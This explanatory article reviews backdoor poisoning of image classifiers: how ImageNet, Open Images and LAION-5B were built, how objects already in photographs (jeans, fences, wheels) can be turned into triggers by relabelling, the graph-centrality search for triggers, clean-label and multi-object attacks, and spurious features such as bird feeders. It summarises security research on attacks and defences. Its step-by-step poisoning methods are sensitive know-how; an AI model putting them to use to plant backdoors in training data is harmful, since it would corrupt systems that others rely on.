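# Exploitable correlations in public image datasets: poisoning, auditing and provenance

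## How image datasets are built and how backdoor attacks use them

An image classifier is a program that assigns photographs to classes such as "table" or "chair". It learns to do this from a training dataset, a large collection of labelled photographs, so anyone who can change the collection can change what the classifier does. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple case. Some photographs of tables happen to show a pencil on the table. An attacker changes the label of these photographs from "table" to "chair", but leaves the images themselves and the labels of tables without a pencil unchanged. If the attack works, a classifier trained on this data calls anything beside a pencil a chair, and otherwise makes no unusual mistakes.

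Researchers call it poisoning when someone changes part of the training data to make the model behave as they want. The resulting behaviour is a backdoor, which stays hidden on ordinary inputs and appears when a trigger, here the pencil, is present.

In this case the attacker adds nothing to the pictures, since ordinary photographs already show pencils on tables. This raises the questions of whether the pairing is dangerous even when nobody changes the labels, and whether someone who inspects the data or has a record of its origin could tell a planted association from an innocent one. The answers depend largely on how the dataset was built.

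### Three ways to build a dataset

The builders of ImageNet, long the standard benchmark for object recognition, took concepts from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, and entered the synonyms into several image search engines. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that search engines limit how many pictures they return, so the builders added longer versions of the queries ("whippet" also became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared each picture with a definition of the concept and voted on whether the object was there. Difficult concepts needed more votes. For example, a good consensus on whether a picture showed a Burmese cat might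 need five people, far more than for a cat of any breed.

"ImageNet" usually refers to a subset of the dataset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs, each with a single label. The workers who checked the labels were told to accept a picture regardless of clutter or the number of objects in it. Some wrong labels got past their voting, and even a correct label names only one of the objects in view. Identifying the others requires adding the missing labels, which Wenger and colleagues did with outside software.

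Open Images was built in the opposite order, starting with photographs and then assigning classes to them. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018), in *The Open Images Dataset V4*, began with all the pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr that had a licence permitting reuse. They removed those that also appeared elsewhere on the internet, partly to exclude the simple pictures that search engines favour. About nine million remained. Image classifiers proposed labels from a list of 19,794 classes, and people confirmed or rejected the proposals. Each photograph therefore has several labels, which record whether people found particular classes in it. Whether it contains any of the other classes is unknown. Annotators also drew boxes around objects from 600 classes in 1.9 million of the photographs, with about eight boxes in each.

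Labels like these can be used to count how often two objects appear in the same photograph. This count measures their co-occurrence, although it misses any object that nobody checked for. Kuznetsova and colleagues also kept each picture's Flickr address, author, licence and hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. These details are part of an image's provenance, the record of where the image and its label came from and what people have done to them since.

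LAION-5B is a list of web addresses and captions for pictures, without the pictures themselves, from LAION, a non-profit research organisation. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) took the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions are alt-text, the words that a page displays if a picture cannot load. They checked how well each caption fitted its picture with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. They discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. This removed about nine in ten of roughly 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion. Each entry gives the picture's address, caption, height and width, the similarity score, and automatic scores for watermarks and unsuitable content.

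No crowd workers checked the entries. The datasheet *Appendix (LAION-5B)* states that there is "no hard class label" and that the builders cannot guarantee that the linked pictures will continue to exist. LAION (2024) has since replaced the collection with Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion of the original pairs and also supplies links rather than pictures. LAION says its datasets offer "only links to content on the public web, with no images". Each user has to download the pictures, and the owner of a website can put a different picture at the same address before they do.

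These differences affect who could carry out the pencil attack. The builders of ImageNet and Open Images assign the labels, so the people who could change them are mostly those inside the project or those who pass on an altered copy. In LAION-5B, the picture and its text both come from a web page. The page's owner could write "chair" in the alt-text for a picture of a table with a pencil on it, though the pair would still have had to pass the similarity filter when the dataset was collected.

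### Training on clean and poisoned examples

The model $F_\theta$ has adjustable numbers, written together as $\theta$. Given an image $x$, the model outputs $F_\theta(x)$, and a loss function $l(y, F_\theta(x))$ measures how far this output is from the label $y$. Training makes many small changes to $\theta$ to reduce the total loss. This procedure does not distinguish the object named by the label from the rest of the picture, so the model can use other objects, such as pencils, if they help predict the label.

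An attacker's changes divide the dataset into clean examples $D_c$ and poisoned examples $D_p$. In a poisoned example the image $x_p$ contains the trigger, and the label $y_p$ is the attacker's choice. Wenger and colleagues write the training problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} l(y, F_\theta(x)) \; + \sum_{(x_p,y_p)\in D_p} l(y_p, F_\theta(x_p)).$$

The left-hand sum falls when the model classifies a bare table as a table, and the right-hand sum falls when it classifies a table with a pencil as a chair. The pencil consistently separates the two groups, so a model can make both sums small by relying on it. The attacker needs the clean examples as much as the poisoned ones, because without them the model could learn to classify every table as a chair, and people would notice that error.

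The two sums make the analysis easier, but the training program adds up the loss over a single undivided list. In this setting, the attacker has access only to the data, not to the program or the model. The poisoning rate is the share of the list that the attacker has poisoned.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, ask two things of a successful attack: the trigger has to work, and the model's performance on ordinary images has to stay roughly where it would have been without the attack. There is a standard measure for each, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define both as probabilities over a set of test images. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly:

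$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\,[F_\theta(x) = y].$$

The trigger success rate, which they call the attack success rate, is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. If $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger in it, then

$$\text{trigger success rate} = \Pr\,[F_\theta(T(x)) = y_p].$$

The test for trigger success rate should leave out real chairs, since calling a chair beside a pencil a chair is correct and doesn't show that the trigger works. More importantly, the rate means little unless one also knows how often a model trained on untampered data makes the same mistake.

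A model that keeps getting one class wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and the wrong answers look alike. This makes backdoors hard to detect in practice. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme produced about 19,000 models, about half of them with backdoors (which it called "trojans"), and had teams of researchers try to identify which models had them. Many of the false alarms were ordinary classification errors.

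### Kinds of trigger and kinds of poisoning

Most research on backdoors uses digital triggers, which are patterns of pixels, such as a small coloured square, edited into a picture after it is taken. A physical trigger is a real object that was in the scene when the picture was taken. To use a digital trigger against a working system, the attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the classifier. A physical trigger only requires the attacker to put a pencil on the table or, in another example from Wenger and colleagues, a plant beside a coffee cup.

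Physical triggers are harder to study than digital ones. A researcher can stamp the same square on any number of existing pictures and compare each one with and without it. For a physical trigger, somebody has to take photographs with the object in them, and these will also differ from the photographs without it in lighting, angle and other ways. The makers of one earlier dataset told Wenger and colleagues that it had taken months to put together, though it had only 10 classes and roughly 3,000 images. Wenger and colleagues therefore turned to public collections, where the photographs already exist and only the labels need to change.

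Reese and colleagues call a trigger global if it works on images of every class, and class-conditional if it works only on images of a particular one. An attacker who relabels only images of tables risks creating a class-conditional trigger, because the model may learn that a table with a pencil is a chair but still recognise a notebook with a pencil. The attacker can avoid this by relabelling pictures of several classes that contain a pencil (desks, notebooks, glasses), so that the pencil is the only thing they have in common.

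These attacks all use relabelled poisoning, in which the image and its label no longer match. In clean-label poisoning, every label is still correct. In one example, Khaddaj and colleagues paste computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and keep the label "cat". The aim is for a hat on another animal to push the model towards "cat". Although hats are everyday objects, these are digital triggers because they were added by editing the images. According to Abbasi and colleagues, more elaborate clean-label attacks alter the pixels of a correctly labelled image to change how the model represents it internally.

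An inspector would therefore look for different evidence of each attack. The pencil attack leaves every image file unchanged, so comparing the files with their original hashes reveals nothing, and the evidence is the mismatch between picture and label. In the hat attack, somebody has altered the pictures, but their labels would pass inspection. The boundary between the two kinds of attack is not always sharp when each image has only one label, because a photograph of a table, a pencil and a chair can be correctly labelled "chair".

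### Three claims in the phrase "natural backdoor"

Several authors use the term "natural" backdoor, which can refer to three claims that need different evidence. The first is that two objects co-occur in a dataset, which anyone with adequate labels can check by counting. The second is that a model has learned the correlation, so that its predictions change when one of the objects appears or disappears. Checking this requires training a model and testing it. The third and strongest claim is that an attacker can use the correlation to cause an error of their choosing. This requires showing that the trigger shifts predictions to the class the attacker wants on most of the images they care about, and that the attacker can get the trigger into the picture.

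A count of pencils on tables does not show that a model relies on pencils, and a model that does rely on them may still not help an attacker. If pencils lie mostly on tables and all the labels are correct, a model can learn to associate pencils with tables. An attacker who wants the answer "chair" gains nothing from this, because the attack links pencils to "chair" by relabelling images.

The objects that suit relabelling best may be poor triggers without it. Wenger and colleagues treat classes as points in a graph, link those that share photographs, and look for objects that appear often and beside many other classes. An attacker can use such an object to poison many classes at once. But if pencils appear beside desks, notebooks and glasses, a pencil is weak evidence for any one of them.

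Published papers use "natural backdoor" in two senses. For Wenger and colleagues, a natural backdoor dataset is a subset of a public collection, made up of one trigger object and the classes it can poison. The subset produces a backdoor only after someone relabels part of it. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the term for a weakness in a model trained normally on clean data. Someone can exploit this weakness by applying a fixed change to the input that makes the model output a different class, even though people still see the original one.

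The two papers also assume different attackers. Wenger and colleagues' attacker can alter the training data but has no access to the model during training. Tao and colleagues' attacker has the finished model and a few sample images, and searches for a trigger that works. The search may find a small patch of pixels that resembles no object in the photographs, and counting which objects appear together would not have revealed such a trigger.

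*EX-RAY* (2021) uses the phrase in a similar sense. One of its examples is a model that has to distinguish two kinds of bird so alike that a backdoor between them is hard to avoid. Khaddaj and colleagues apply the phrase to features of unmodified data, such as the tennis balls in ImageNet. Reese and colleagues use "natural trojans" for vulnerabilities that arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass.

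A candidate trigger is an object that co-occurs with other classes often enough that an attacker could turn it into a trigger by relabelling images. A natural trigger is a feature that already leads a model trained on untampered data to predict a particular class. For example, grass might lead the model to predict "cow" for a picture with no cow.

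## Experiments that turn objects already in the photographs into triggers

Testing a physical trigger used to require photographing it many times. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) did this for face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 2,670 of which showed the volunteer with one of seven triggers, including sunglasses, a bandana, a strip of white tape and clip-on earrings. To build a backdoor, they labelled the photographs containing one trigger with the name of a single target person and trained a model on these together with correctly labelled photographs. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the seven triggers succeeded at least 98% of the time in VGG16, a standard network. The earrings succeeded only 69% of the time, which the researchers attributed to the earrings'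 position, since the models were more sensitive to the centre of the face than to its edge.

At least one earlier experiment had used pictures already in a dataset, on a small scale. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, which included 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of a striped wall. The attacker wanted such cars to be classified as birds. This attacker could do more than change data, however. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker controlled the training of one copy and could exaggerate its changes so that they survived the averaging.

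The researchers chose those three kinds of car themselves. In a 2022 study, Wenger and colleagues instead searched a whole dataset for both a trigger and the classes it could poison.

### Finding a trigger by counting

The search is for an object that appears often and alongside many other classes. A co-occurrence table shows both properties. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is the number of photographs that contain both class $i$ and class $j$.

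Wenger and colleagues turn this table into their graph of classes, in which the weight of a link is the number of shared photographs. They drop any link whose weight is below a threshold, which was 15 in the main experiments, and call the resulting table of weights $A$. They then rank the points by centrality, a family of measures of how well connected a point is. The simplest, degree centrality, adds up the weights of a point's links:

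$$c_i = \sum_k A_{ik}.$$

An unweighted version just counts the links. Betweenness centrality instead looks at the shortest routes through the graph. If $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest routes between points $j$ and $k$, and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through $i$, then

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i \neq k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}.$$

A class scores highly if it connects classes that have no direct link. The study also used closeness, which is high when the routes from a class to all the others are short, and eigenvector centrality, which weights links to well-connected classes more heavily.

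The appendix's definition of distance for weighted closeness looks odd. It adds up the link weights, so two objects that share 200 pictures would be further apart than two that share 20. This may partly explain why weighted closeness produced only three usable triggers in ImageNet, while the unweighted version produced 14.

After choosing a trigger from the ranking, the attacker must decide which of the trigger's neighbours to poison. Poisoning all of them can go wrong. For example, if most of the relabelled pictures contain a tiger as well as a fence, the model could learn to associate tigers, rather than fences, with the attacker's class. The method therefore searches for an independent set, a group of classes with no links between them, and preferably the largest one.

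In a small example, a fence appears with class A in 120 pictures, with B in 90, with C in 60 and with D in 10. A and B share 40 pictures, B and C share 5, and no other pair shares any. A threshold of 15 pictures removes the link between the fence and D, so D drops out. It also removes the link between B and C but keeps the one between A and B.

The fence is now linked to three classes, and its links have a total weight of 270, compared with 160 for A, 130 for B and 60 for C. It also lies on the only shortest path from A to C and the only one from B to C, so its betweenness is 2, while A, B and C each have a betweenness of 0. The fence is therefore the candidate trigger on either measure.

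Of the three remaining classes, only A and B conflict, so the largest independent sets are A with C and B with C. Both have two members, but an attacker might prefer A and C because they offer 180 pictures to relabel, compared with 150 for B and C, and have no pictures in common. B and C share five pictures, which is too few to count as a conflict under the threshold.

Finding the largest independent set is NP-hard, so an exact search can take far too long in a graph with hundreds of classes. Wenger and colleagues instead use an approximation, building a set to which no other class can be added without creating a conflict. They repeat this several times to look for a large set, which may not be the largest.

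### The triggers and the training

The researchers searched for triggers in ImageNet and in a version of Open Images with 483 classes and about 1.7 million pictures. A viable trigger needed at least five classes to poison, each with 200 clean pictures and 50 containing the trigger. The researchers also removed triggers such as "man", "woman" and "human hand", because people who appear in photographs by accident would set off the backdoor.

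Unweighted betweenness left 15 triggers in ImageNet and four in Open Images (wheel, chair, glasses and jeans). The different centrality measures found roughly the same objects but paired them with different classes. Jeans were a trigger in both datasets, and in Open Images the classes they could poison included guitar, motorcycle, umbrella, skateboard and horse. In ImageNet, a chain-link fence was paired mainly with animals, including tigers, cougars, red wolves and Arctic foxes, but also with pickup trucks and baseball players. The wheel in Open Images was paired with trains, airplanes, wheelchairs and ambulances.

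In most of the training experiments, Wenger and colleagues used ten classes with at least 250 clean pictures each and poisoned 20% of the training data. The smallest such dataset would have 2,500 clean pictures and 625 relabelled ones. For example, the clean pictures of a guitar contained no jeans, while the poisoned ones did and were relabelled as the target class. The researchers started with a ResNet50 network already trained on all of ImageNet, replaced its last layer and retrained only the last few layers on the new data. They repeated each experiment three times with a different target class and averaged the results.

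The main results combine the three triggers with the highest betweenness in each dataset:

| Training data | Open Images, clean accuracy | Open Images, trigger success | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79 ± 2% | 0 ± 0% | 81 ± 2% | 0 ± 0% |
| Relabelled, with the independent-set step | 72 ± 1% | 68 ± 3% | 70 ± 3% | 58 ± 10% |
| Relabelled, without that step | 58 ± 5% | 63 ± 8% | 59 ± 4% | 71 ± 8% |

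The attack works on about two in three pictures in Open Images and somewhat fewer in ImageNet. Both rates are well below the results for faces, and also below those of an earlier test that used a bright yellow sticker as the trigger. For that test, the researchers photographed nine classes of household objects themselves. Wenger and colleagues report that it reached 89% clean accuracy and 84% trigger success with the same share of poisoned data. Some loss is unsurprising, because jeans vary in colour, size and position much more than a sticker does.

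Clean accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet. A developer who knew roughly what accuracy to expect from this data could notice either drop, though the researchers describe the Open Images one as small.

The independent-set step mainly protects clean accuracy. Skipping it lowered clean accuracy by a further 14 points in Open Images and 11 in ImageNet. Its effect on the trigger is less clear, because without it trigger success was slightly lower in Open Images but 13 points higher in ImageNet. The ImageNet gap is not much larger than the spread between runs. Even so, only the Open Images result supports the argument that overlapping classes weaken the trigger.

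The choice of network made a moderate difference. With jeans as the trigger in Open Images, the attack worked best on ResNet, with 77% clean accuracy and 75% trigger success. Trigger success was 69% on VGG16, 67% on DenseNet and lowest on Inception, at 61% with 70% clean accuracy. The order was similar in ImageNet, where trigger success ranged from 59% to 71%.

The researchers also varied the share of poisoned data from 1% to 30%. As that share increased, the trigger succeeded more often and, more surprisingly, clean accuracy also rose.

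All these figures are for datasets in which every class is poisoned. In another test with jeans, Wenger and colleagues added ten randomly chosen unpoisoned classes, after removing pictures in which these overlapped with the poisoned classes. Trigger success was 63% in Open Images and 58% in ImageNet, with clean accuracy at 69% and 64%. They suggest that better-tuned training would recover some of the loss. The backdoor still works when half the classes are unpoisoned, but the test used only twenty classes, far fewer than the thousand in ImageNet.

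The June 2022 preprint of *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) has the same main accuracy figures as the NeurIPS version published later that year. The preprint describes physical backdoors as able to resist "all" defences against digital triggers, which the NeurIPS version changes to "most". Four detection methods did badly on these models in both versions, but the NeurIPS version adds a fifth, which did better.

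### What the 0% figure means

In models without a backdoor, the trigger never caused a picture to be classified as the target class. The changed labels created the backdoor. Jeans already appeared beside guitars and motorcycles in the source photographs, but this alone was of no use to an attacker.

That conclusion holds for this design, which was unlikely to reveal a natural trigger. The search favours objects that, like the pencil, are poor clues to any one class. The researchers also chose the target classes. If jeans did push an untampered model towards some class, it would be the one they usually appear with, and a test with three other targets could miss it.

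The clean training pictures also exclude the trigger by definition. If the comparison model was retrained only on these, it had almost no chance during retraining to learn any association with jeans. Its earlier training on the full ImageNet collection had included jeans, but its final layer was new. The 0% is therefore good evidence that the method's backdoors depend on relabelling, but much weaker evidence about what a model learns from a dataset in which jeans and guitars appear together under correct labels.

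Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) come closer to this second question in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. They added correctly labelled photographs of one person, the target, wearing sunglasses to the training data of face-recognition models. They then tested whether the models would mistake a different person in the same sunglasses for the target. For four of the five pairs of people they tried, the models never did, whether the added photographs made up 5% or 10% of the target's pictures.

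In the fifth pair, the success rate was 35% at the lower share and 81.5% at the higher one. Even with no added photographs, the model mistook the second person in sunglasses for the target 26% of the time. Dao and colleagues think this happened because the target wore eyeglasses of a similar shape in some of the ordinary photographs. When they removed the training pictures that most resembled the trigger, the success rate dropped sharply.

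This result makes the 0% look less general. A correlation in correctly labelled photographs usually failed as a trigger here, but it worked when the object resembled something the model already associated with the target. The added photographs were also a small part of one class among ten, so the experiment did not test what happens when an object appears in most of a class's pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball is a more extreme case, because the trigger is the object the target class is named after.

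*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) likewise reports that, across the field, attacks that keep every label correct generally need more poisoned data and still succeed less often. Dao and colleagues overcame this only by altering pixels. They added faint noise to ordinary pictures of the target, calculating it so that training on the altered pictures would have much the same effect as training on mislabelled pictures with sunglasses. Their strongest version raised the success rate to at least 85% for all five pairs.

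### How far the result carries

The attack was easier in the 2022 experiments than it would be against a working system. A fifth of the training data was poisoned, which would be hard for an outsider to achieve. The datasets were also small, and the networks had been pretrained to recognise objects before the poisoned pictures were introduced, so the results do not show how the backdoor would develop in a large model trained from scratch.

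Every training picture of a guitar with jeans also had the wrong label, because the correctly labelled ones were never included. An attacker who changed only some labels in a public dataset would leave many correctly labelled pictures, from which the model would learn the opposite. The experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* gave only the attacker pictures of green cars, and the paper notes that the shared model loses the backdoor sooner if other participants have pictures with similar features.

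A backdoor is supposed to stay hidden on ordinary inputs, but some of these triggers would expose it. Most ambulances and wheelchairs have visible wheels, so a model trained to give the wrong class whenever a wheel appears will fail on a typical photograph of an ambulance, and its owner will quickly notice. Clean accuracy does not capture this failure because it is measured only on pictures without the trigger.

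Jeans have the same weakness in a milder form. Wenger and colleagues excluded "man" and "woman" because people appear in pictures by accident, and jeans usually appear because a person is wearing them. Some of these models may have learned to respond to people rather than denim. The researchers' heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that influenced the prediction, give some evidence for this. The highlighted area touched the jeans in only 41% of the Open Images pictures they inspected, compared with 28% for wheels and 83% for chairs.

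The fence and the chair are more plausible as triggers for an attack, because someone could put one next to the object. The researchers acknowledge that how useful a trigger is depends on the attacker's situation.

The labels are a further source of error in the ImageNet results. The additional labels the search needed came from a classifier trained by other researchers. Wenger and colleagues labelled 20 random pictures by hand to choose a confidence cut-off for counting an object as present, and set it at 0.994. At that cut-off, the classifier named 14 objects that were not there and missed 16 that were.

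With an average of 2.9 objects per picture, 20 pictures would have about 58 labels, so roughly one label in four may have been wrong. These errors put some pictures without the trigger into the poisoned set and leave some with the trigger in the clean set. Both would tend to weaken the backdoor, so the ImageNet figures may understate what an attacker with accurate labels could do. The list of candidate triggers is less reliable, because some of the counted co-occurrences never existed.

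### Combinations of objects as triggers

Wenger and colleagues also considered whether two objects could together serve as a trigger. They counted the classes that pairs of triggers had in common and found that a chain-link fence and a website shared 111 classes, most of them animals. They took this to suggest that attacks with several triggers were realistic, but did not test the idea on trained models.

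In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) trained models using combinations of objects already in the photographs as triggers. Their attacker works for a company that labels pictures for others, and so can change labels but not images. The attacked models are multi-label, meaning that they list all the objects in a picture. In the main example, from COCO, a dataset with 80 categories of everyday objects, the trigger is a person, a car and a traffic light in the same picture. The attacker finds the training pictures that contain all three and deletes "traffic light" from their labels. The model should then overlook traffic lights in such scenes and report them correctly elsewhere.

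With 1.5% of the training pictures relabelled, the attack worked 89% of the time in one type of model and 96% in another. The researchers counted only pictures that an untampered model got right, because the untampered models also missed the traffic light in 10% and 37% of these scenes.

Although 1.5% is a much smaller share than 20%, it involves more relabelled pictures here because COCO is large. Chen and colleagues give 280 pictures as about 0.35% of the COCO training set, which puts the whole set at around 80,000 and the poisoned part at around 1,200. That is nearly twice the 625 relabelled pictures in a ten-class dataset of the minimum size used by Wenger's group. The task also differs, since the model has to omit one label from a list rather than replace a picture's only label.

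Chen and colleagues compared triggers made of two to six categories, with 280 poisoned pictures for each, and found that longer combinations worked less well. They attribute this to the many partial versions that a long combination has. Pictures with only some of the categories keep their correct labels, and these leftover labels teach the model to keep reporting the object that the attacker wants it to miss.

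### Later use of the method

The University of Chicago group released its code, which others can use to build such datasets from large image collections, according to the project page, UChicago SAND Lab's *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues list the datasets and the search method among the resources for research on physical triggers, and observe that these both expose the threat and make it easier to carry out.

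Even after the release, Dao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no public benchmark datasets for physical backdoors, and they took more than 21,000 photographs of ten volunteers, along with 2,000 of cats. They probably needed their own photographs partly because a study of faces requires many pictures of the same people with and without the same object, and general collections such as Open Images are not organised that way.

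Other researchers edit objects into existing pictures instead of taking new photographs or searching for pictures that already contain a suitable object. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (2023) automates this. A language model proposes objects that would make suitable triggers, an image generator inserts them, and a vision-language model checks that the result looks natural. The attacker can later activate the backdoor with a real object of the same kind. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) applies a similar idea to federated learning. It uses an image editor that follows written instructions to add, for example, black sunglasses to a person or a small blue cap above a road sign.

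An attacker who edits pictures is not limited to the objects already in the dataset. The attacker can choose a rare trigger, so that the backdoor does not go off by accident as it would with a wheel or a pair of jeans, and can make as many examples as the attack needs. But if an edited picture replaces one whose hash the dataset's builders recorded, an integrity check that compares the two files' hashes will show the change.

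## Objects, backgrounds and watermarks that mislead models trained on untampered data

People often photograph hummingbirds at feeders. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that about 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Nobody tampered with these pictures or their labels, yet several classifiers trained on ImageNet classify a picture of a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird.

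Hummingbird feeders appear in ImageNet's training pictures only under the label "hummingbird", whereas the jeans and chain-link fences that Wenger and colleagues used as triggers appear beside many classes. The feeders are therefore an excellent clue to the class but would be poorly suited to relabelling.

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish three degrees of the problem. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the class object but can appear without it. It is spurious if the classifier has learned to treat it as a sign of the class. It is harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. Only a harmful feature is a natural trigger. Relying on context is not always a fault, since people also use it to become more confident about what they see.

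A harmful feature can make classifiers assign a class to pictures that don't belong to it. Graffiti leads them to answer "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves lead them to answer "koala". Accuracy on the usual test pictures doesn't reveal this, because those pictures don't include graffiti without a train. A feature can also appear in two classes and make classifiers mistake one for the other. Water jets appear in ImageNet's pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and classifiers mistake many fountains with jets for fireboats.

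### Splitting a class score into parts

To find such features, Neuhaus and colleagues took apart the score that a network gives each class. The network first turns a picture $x$ into a list of internal measurements $\phi(x)_j$, of which a ResNet50 has 2,048. It then multiplies each by a weight $w_{kj}$ for class $k$ and adds up the products:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j + b_k.$$

The researchers collected the list of products, $\psi_k(x)$, for every training picture of the class. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions $v_l$ along which these lists vary most. Hummingbirds at feeders form a subgroup that differs from the other hummingbird pictures in a consistent way, so one direction may correspond to feeders. The contribution of direction $l$ to the score is

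$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = s_l \; v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x) - m_k\big),$$

where $m_k$ is the average list for the class and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The part after $s_l$ measures how far the picture lies from the average along $v_l$, and multiplying by $s_l$ converts that distance into points on the score. The contributions of all the directions, plus a constant, add up exactly to $f_k(x)$.

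To see what a component represents, the researchers started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels, within a limit, to make $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ as large as possible. For one hummingbird component, the resulting image had feeder-like shapes but no bird. The technique needs a robust model, one trained to withstand small malicious changes to pixels, because an ordinary model would produce meaningless noise.

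They did this for the 128 components with the most variation in each class, and kept the ten whose generated images the model most confidently assigned to that class. For each of these, a machine-learning researcher looked at the generated image, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, and heat maps of the areas that mattered. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly missed the class object.

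This first pass through all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours, at about 45 seconds per class, and produced 337 components. A second person checked them and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 features in 233 classes. The total depends on one model, ten components per class and the judgement of two people, so it is not a complete count of the features in ImageNet that could mislead a classifier.

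In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) choose directions by their relevance to the prediction, not by how much the network's measurements vary along them. They argue that the measurements may vary a lot in ways that hardly affect the network's answer. In one example, their method divides the evidence for "basketball" into the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. Neuhaus and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they multiply the measurements by the class weights before looking for variation.

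Singla and Feizi (2021) used a looser criterion in the earlier *Salient ImageNet*. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. They examined five neurons of a robust network for each of 232 classes. Five crowd workers judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority judged that 160 of the 1,160 neurons, spread over 93 classes, responded to something spurious.

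Singla and Feizi added noise to either the core or the spurious regions of images. For the class "drake", noise in spurious regions lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet50 by more than 40%, while noise on the bird itself lowered it by less than 5%. Across all classes, the accuracy of four standard networks did not differ significantly between noise in core regions and noise in spurious regions.

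This is good evidence that models use a duck's surroundings when the duck is in the picture. It doesn't show whether the surroundings alone would produce the answer "drake", which matters more to an attacker. By Neuhaus and colleagues' count, the Salient ImageNet method, which uses the looser criterion, eventually found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it missed the bird feeder. They attribute this to its use of single neurons, because different neurons often respond to much the same pictures.

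### Photographs with the feature but not the object

To test their features on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 features, each from a different class, and used $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ to rank pictures from Open Images. For each feature, they kept 75 pictures that two people agreed showed the feature but not the class object. These 7,500 pictures make up the Spurious ImageNet test.

The score for a class compares these pictures with genuine test pictures of the class. If $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives class $k$, the score is

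$$\text{AUC}_k = \Pr\,[\,p_k(x_{\text{genuine}}) > p_k(x_{\text{misleading}})\,],$$

for one picture drawn at random from each group. A model that ignores feeders should score close to 1 for "hummingbird", and one that cannot tell a feeder from a hummingbird would score 0.5. The researchers average this over the 100 classes:

| Model | Training | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
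| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
| ViT-L | CLIP method on LAION-2B | 0.912 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of the dataset, with about 21,000 classes. A score of 0.630 means that a misleading picture outranked a genuine one in 37% of comparisons. The rate was about 20% for the ConvNeXt-L trained only on the 1,000 classes and about 9% for the ViT-L. These models are several years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show that larger training sets had already reduced the effect without removing it.

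The researchers kept a picture of a feeder only if at least two of four chosen classifiers misclassified it, so the scores do not measure how often classifiers make this mistake. The robust ResNet50 was one of the four and also supplied the features, which probably explains part of its low score.

The list of classes also matters. A classifier with 1,000 classes has to choose one of them for every picture, and none of them is "bird feeder", so "hummingbird" may be the least bad answer for a picture of a bird feeder. ImageNet-21k has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, which are all among the 100 misleading features. This may be one reason why training on it helps, apart from the number of pictures.

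The test does avoid a weakness of experiments that change the background but keep the object. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which compares 18 versions of CLIP, points out that a wrong answer in such an experiment may come from confusing two similar classes and have little to do with the background.

### Removing a known feature from the score

Once the score is in parts, the simplest remedy is to leave out the bad ones. Neuhaus and colleagues call this SpuFix. If $B$ is the set of components that people marked as spurious for class $k$, the corrected score $g_k$ is the old one minus every positive contribution from $B$:

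$$g_k(x) = f_k(x) \; - \sum_{l \in B,\; \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) > 0} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x).$$

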